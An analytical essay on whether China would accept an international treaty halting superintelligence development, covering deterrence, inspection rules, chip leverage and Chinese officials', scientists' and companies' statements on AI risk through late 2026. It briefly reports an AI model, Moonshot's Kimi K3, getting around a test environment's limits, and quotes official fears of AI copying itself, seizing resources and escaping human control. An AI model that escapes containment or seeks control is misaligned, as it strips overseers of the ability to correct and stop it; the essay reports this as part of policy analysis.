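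Scher and colleagues add newer cases, including the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the strikes on Iran in June 2025. None of the targets had a nuclear weapon. North Korea had one by the time the United Nations imposed sanctions on it in 2006, and no country bombed it. The record therefore supports force against weak states but provides very little evidence about China, which could answer a strike on a data centre with a nuclear attack on American cities.

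Yudkowsky accepts the risk that striking a data centre could start a nuclear war, because he thinks leaving it running would be worse. An American president who agreed with him might order the strike, but one who thought a Chinese cluster had a 5 per cent chance of ending the world would have to weigh that against the chance of nuclear war, and might well leave the cluster alone. Chinese leaders could work this out too, so the threat of a strike would deter them less.

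The draft's formal procedure would not help much either. A government accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council could then order an inspection, and the country would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the Council decides by consensus, and China and the United States both sit on it, so either could block an inspection of its own sites or a finding that it had broken the rules. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a council of 15 countries approve inspections by majority vote. China or the United States could lose such a vote, which makes the rule easier to enforce but gives both a strong reason not to sign. Scher's later paper suggests international search warrants, possibly issued by a judge whose appointment the host country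 had approved. He notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention already gives its members a right to short-notice inspections that no country may refuse, and that no member has ever used it.

If China blocked an inspection, the draft would still let the United States act alone on credible evidence. Short of force, the United States could restrict trade, freeze assets, refuse visas and appeal to the UN Security Council, where China has another veto. These measures would hurt China, but the United States already uses several of them, and they have not made China give up AI.

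The supply of chips gives Washington more leverage over China. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, and would normally refuse to sell outsiders either the chips or the machines that make them. Joining would open a market that American export controls have partly closed to China for years. The United States could still veto sales of chip-making machines to China, so China would get the chips without the means to make the best ones itself. Access to chips is a real incentive for China to join and stay, but it will weaken as Huawei and other Chinese firms improve their own chips.

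China could also openly withdraw from the agreement. A country would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment before leaving. A government leaving to build superintelligence would be very unlikely to comply, and Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They leave stronger options out of the draft, including kill switches that would let the United States and China each permanently shut down the other's clusters. Either country could then punish cheating without an airstrike, but each would have to trust the other not to use its switch in an unrelated dispute, such as one over Taiwan.

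## What Chinese officials, scientists and companies say about AI risk

Even with good inspections, China would probably keep a treaty only if its leaders feared what the treaty was meant to prevent. They often talk about AI risk, but much of what they say is about social stability and Communist Party rule. A smaller but growing part is about loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Hardly any of it is about stopping development. Since 2023, some Western readers have mistaken worry about stability for fear of losing control, or mistaken one of these concerns for willingness to stop development.

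### The signs people cited in 2023

In April 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI that encouraged some Western readers. The CAC can give orders to Chinese companies but does not negotiate arms treaties, and its draft did not limit how powerful a model could be. Lao Mein read the draft as domestic regulation, and later events support that reading. The CAC softened the rules before they took effect that August, and Chinese companies kept training larger models.

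Lao Mein also reported that Chinese colleagues found the idea of AI risk interesting and did not deny or play down the danger. They said they might change jobs if a company paid well for work on it, then went back to their tasks. This is only an anecdote, like the more encouraging one from Yudkowsky's friends, but it illustrates how people can accept a warning without wanting to act on it.

China's signature of the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023 carried more authority because it committed the government, not just a regulator. The 28 signatory countries, including the United States and Britain, and the European Union accepted that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, whether or not anyone intended it. They promised to study the risks together but made no promise to stop anything, and American and Chinese companies both kept building larger models.

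### Safety for the Party

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials often use it for the security of the political system. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and official language, warned in 2025 that Western researchers were mistaking this for their own concern with AI safety. One of his examples was an AI safety pledge that 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed in December 2024. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment had seen the pledge as a sign of a "surprising consensus" between Chinese and American developers on preventing catastrophe.

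Three months after the pledge, the CAC issued standards for the kind of testing the companies had promised. A developer must write at least 2,000 test questions, update them at least monthly and guard against 31 risks. The list begins with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. Ten of the 17 companies had contributed to the standards. One set of sample questions tests whether a model identifies campaigning for human rights as a possible threat to state power. When Colville's group asked three Chinese models to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, the models from DeepSeek and Zhipu named none and praised the government's work instead.

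The Chinese government announced its Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. In it, China promised to guide the safe development of AI around the world. Because the plan is for developing AI, it offers little evidence that China would support a halt.

Colville offers good evidence of what Chinese companies must test for, but weaker evidence of what Chinese officials fear, because a regulator who worries about a chatbot's views on Taiwan can also worry about a chatbot escaping human control.

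Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, set out his worries about AI in an essay that the CAC's outlet published on 13 September 2026. His priorities matter more than a technical committee's because he is China's intelligence chief. He put social stability first, according to Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column, *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). He feared that people would use deepfakes and influence operations to turn society against itself, and his next concern was cyberattacks. He did not mention human extinction. The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact* (2026) described his concern as an immediate risk to the Party's hold on power, and Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, likewise placed the essay within the Party's effort to keep political control.

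Chen also named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. This gives some support to the reader's 2023 argument that a Party worried about stability might want limits on American AI as well as its own. But Chen proposed strengthening China's AI security, and a minister who expects attacks from American models may well want Chinese models strong enough to repel them.

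### Official warnings about losing control

Chinese regulators have warned about losing control of AI since 2024, and each version of their AI Safety Governance Framework has made the warning stronger. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes the first two versions, and Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) describes the third.

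| Version | What the drafters wrote about loss of control |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | Future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control |
| September 2025 | AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence before doing these things |
| September 2026 | AI has already shown a "self-accelerating trend", and whether it could exceed human control calls for vigilance |

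The 2024 framework said only that the scenario could not be ruled out. Two years later, its successor described a trend already under way. An expert commentary on the website of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) said that a principle added in 2025, "preventing loss of control", was meant to guard against threats to human survival. The framework is guidance, though, and offers developers ways to manage the danger while they continue to develop AI.

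Other official measures follow the same approach. The national emergency response plan of 2025 put AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics. Its drafters may have had a rogue model in mind, but the phrase would also cover an attack by human hackers on a power grid. In May 2026 regulators issued guidelines for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The government intends to have many such agents, so the precautions are sensible. Developers must be able to detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over its decisions.

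Xi Jinping, China's top leader, said at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should always remain under human control. In a longer quotation in the People's Daily article *中国引领人工智能全球治理的三重路径* (Chen Zhimin, 2026), Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses. In the next sentence he urged countries to oppose the overuse of "national security" in AI and the practice of putting one's own security above that of others. Chinese officials commonly make this complaint about American export controls. For Xi, then, keeping AI under control and getting access to chips are parts of one policy, and a halt that left the export controls in place would go against the second part.

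### What the scientists say

Lao Mein thought that Chinese leaders would listen mainly to Chinese experts, and several prominent ones take the long-term danger seriously. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI carried a risk of human extinction. On 9 January 2026 the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, printed his conversation with one of its commentators under the title *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence") (Peng and Zeng, 2026). Its publication there shows that superintelligence is a respectable topic in China, but not that the Party shares Zeng's opinions.

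*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* traces the views of three other scientists through years of their speeches and papers. Most were in Chinese and for Chinese audiences, so they are unlikely to have been meant to impress foreigners. Scientists in China avoid contradicting the Party, but they have some freedom to speak on issues where it has not yet settled on a view.

Huang Tiejun comes closest to supporting a halt. He chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory, and signed the Future of Life Institute's pause letter in 2023. In a mid-2025 interview, he said the letter was the reason GPT-5 had not yet appeared, which is implausible, since OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime. But in the same interview he said people should respond to the risk by building better defences, not by slowing down, and compared this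 to making a stronger shield instead of blunting a spear. Yudkowsky would object that nobody yet knows how to build such defences. Huang has also said he doubts that people will ever invest as much in safety as in development.

Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposes that AI safety and capability should advance at the same rate, which would form a 45-degree line on a graph of one against the other. If safety fell behind, developers would have to speed up safety research or slow down capability development to restore the balance. Zhou has focused on speeding up safety research, and his laboratory does some of the best Chinese work on testing models for dangerous abilities. Someone who thought safety could not catch up could use his rule to argue for a halt.

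Zhang Bo, a founder of the field in China, worries more about the present. He said in 2022 that people had expected to lose control of machines only when the machines approached or surpassed human intelligence, but had already lost it while the machines were still rudimentary. He was referring to deepfakes and unreliable neural networks. He recommends thorough testing and supervision throughout a system's development and use. He is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security, which gives him a commercial reason to stress the problem.

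### Companies that want models to improve themselves

Chinese developers are working towards recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, which can then do the same. This is one of the things Western researchers fear most. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that reviews Chinese reactions, reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab argues that many Westerners underestimate China's progress on recursive self-improvement, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it.

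The leaders of these companies know about some of the risks. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, co-wrote a paper warning that the behaviour of agents can be "untrustworthy". Moonshot's model Kimi K3 got around the limits of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute in August 2026, so escapes are not limited to American models. But at the end of 2025 none of the leading Chinese companies had published a safety policy like those of their American rivals, in which developers state what they will test for and what they will do if a test goes badly.

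jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now expect AI as capable as a person but do not yet expect superintelligence. If that is right, their leaders see a very large prize and a danger they can probably manage, which are the beliefs most likely to keep a company racing. It would also explain how Tencent's scientist can find self-improvement plain. Yudkowsky's argument against it depends on where the process ends, and someone who expects it to level off near human ability has much less to fear.

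### "Fearmongering"

The American warnings of September 2026 reached Chinese readers. On 10 September, Guangming Online carried a Global Times report that three Anthropic researchers thought out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade (translated in Cowhig, 2026, *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*). The Global Times, a nationalist newspaper owned by the People's Daily, also attacked Anthropic's calls to slow AI as a "Cold War" tactic.

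Thorbecke reports that Beijing dismissed some of the warnings as "fearmongering" and saw the calls for a slower pace as an attempt to hold China back. This is the closest thing to a Chinese refusal to stop. However, the proposal came from an American company that was in the lead, while Washington was restricting China's supply of chips, so the response doesn't show that China would reject a treaty that bound both countries and reopened the chip market. It does suggest that Salib and Goldstein are right to expect China to be suspicious of any deal that keeps it in second place.

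Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that worried the Americans. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could feel the risks too, though he acknowledged the need for balance. Huawei makes the chips those developers would use. If other executives share his view, China's leading companies will ask for limits only after building something that frightens them, which Yudkowsky thinks could easily be too late.

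### The *Qiushi* warning

The starkest official warning came two months later, in the 16 November 2026 issue of *Qiushi*, the theoretical journal of the Party's Central Committee. An author with the byline Qing Yuan wrote in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint. Qing added that in an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival.

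Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs. Since it is a journal article, some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Some Chinese readers also take the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress. But on 27 November the journal's website repeated the warning word for word in a shorter piece, Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

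Qing wrote in Chinese for Party readers. Regulators released the 2026 safety framework in English as well as Chinese, and Thorbecke thinks they were aiming it at the West. Qing's article is therefore better evidence than the framework of what Party officials may now hear from their own side. It also partly answers Lao Mein's point about the Politburo, because the warning no longer has to come from a few fringe Americans.

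The remedies Qing proposes are much milder than the warning. Qing asks for faster research on detecting risks, for monitoring and emergency responses, and for red lines. Qing also says governments should leave industry reasonable room to experiment and let each country choose its own way of regulating. Qing does not propose slowing down AI development. A ban on superintelligence could in principle be one of the red lines, but Qing does not say what they would be.

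Because the great powers trust each other so little, Qing would first build trust through successful projects on subjects that are not sensitive, such as climate warnings, public health, disaster relief and everyday applications. Yudkowsky would start with the most dangerous training runs and the most intrusive inspections. Qing complains that negotiations over a single technical standard often take years. Working up from climate warnings to data centres would take much longer, which would suit a government that thinks the danger is real but distant.

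Qing blames part of the mistrust on "individual countries" that impose export controls, and says the mistrust has made joint work on military AI and risk assessment harder. MIRI's draft treaty offers access to chips, which would address some of this complaint.

Qing also doesn't estimate the probability of the danger. A reader who puts it at 0.1 per cent, too low for a halt in the earlier example, and a reader who puts it at 20 per cent could both agree with every sentence in the article.

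### What Trump and Xi agreed

On 26 September 2026, the same month Xi visited Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a formal AI dialogue, with a session to follow in November, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). They also agreed on the incident line. Thorbecke points out that such lines work only if someone answers. During the 2023 spy-balloon crisis, the Pentagon's Chinese counterparts declined its call.

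Trump had meanwhile begun to call AI "super intelligence", and on 29 September he ordered federal agencies to use the term. CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reported that, before the order, China's foreign ministry had said it respected the change and attached importance to it. The new name also covers ordinary AI, so neither government's use of it is evidence that they were discussing superintelligence in Yudkowsky's sense.

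Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the *Qiushi* article appeared. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), opens with Xi's wish for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", then turns to trade, drugs and illegal migration. It adds little to what Xi had already said about AI. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), he urged the two countries to deal with AI's security risks together and keep it under human control.

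The American account went further. On 20 November Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", but did not explain what they were. The same day his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the leaders had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). None of the written statements released after the talks included this agreement. When Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments put it in writing.

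The two accounts are compatible. Xi has been asking for human control since July, and Chinese officials may have summarised the conversation more briefly than Bessent did. But an agreement that only one side has announced, in a television interview, is a weak basis for anything that needs inspectors. The agreement also concerns how armed forces use AI, so a country could keep an officer in charge of every missile and still train a superintelligence.

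Trump was more reluctant than Xi about international AI rules in general. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts their positions in its headline, and Trump objected at the same summit where he and Xi discussed guardrails. Xi's position was easier to take, because cooperation on safety and human control would not require any Chinese company to stop training. The leaders parted without settling their disputes over AI chips and export controls, which would directly affect a halt, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
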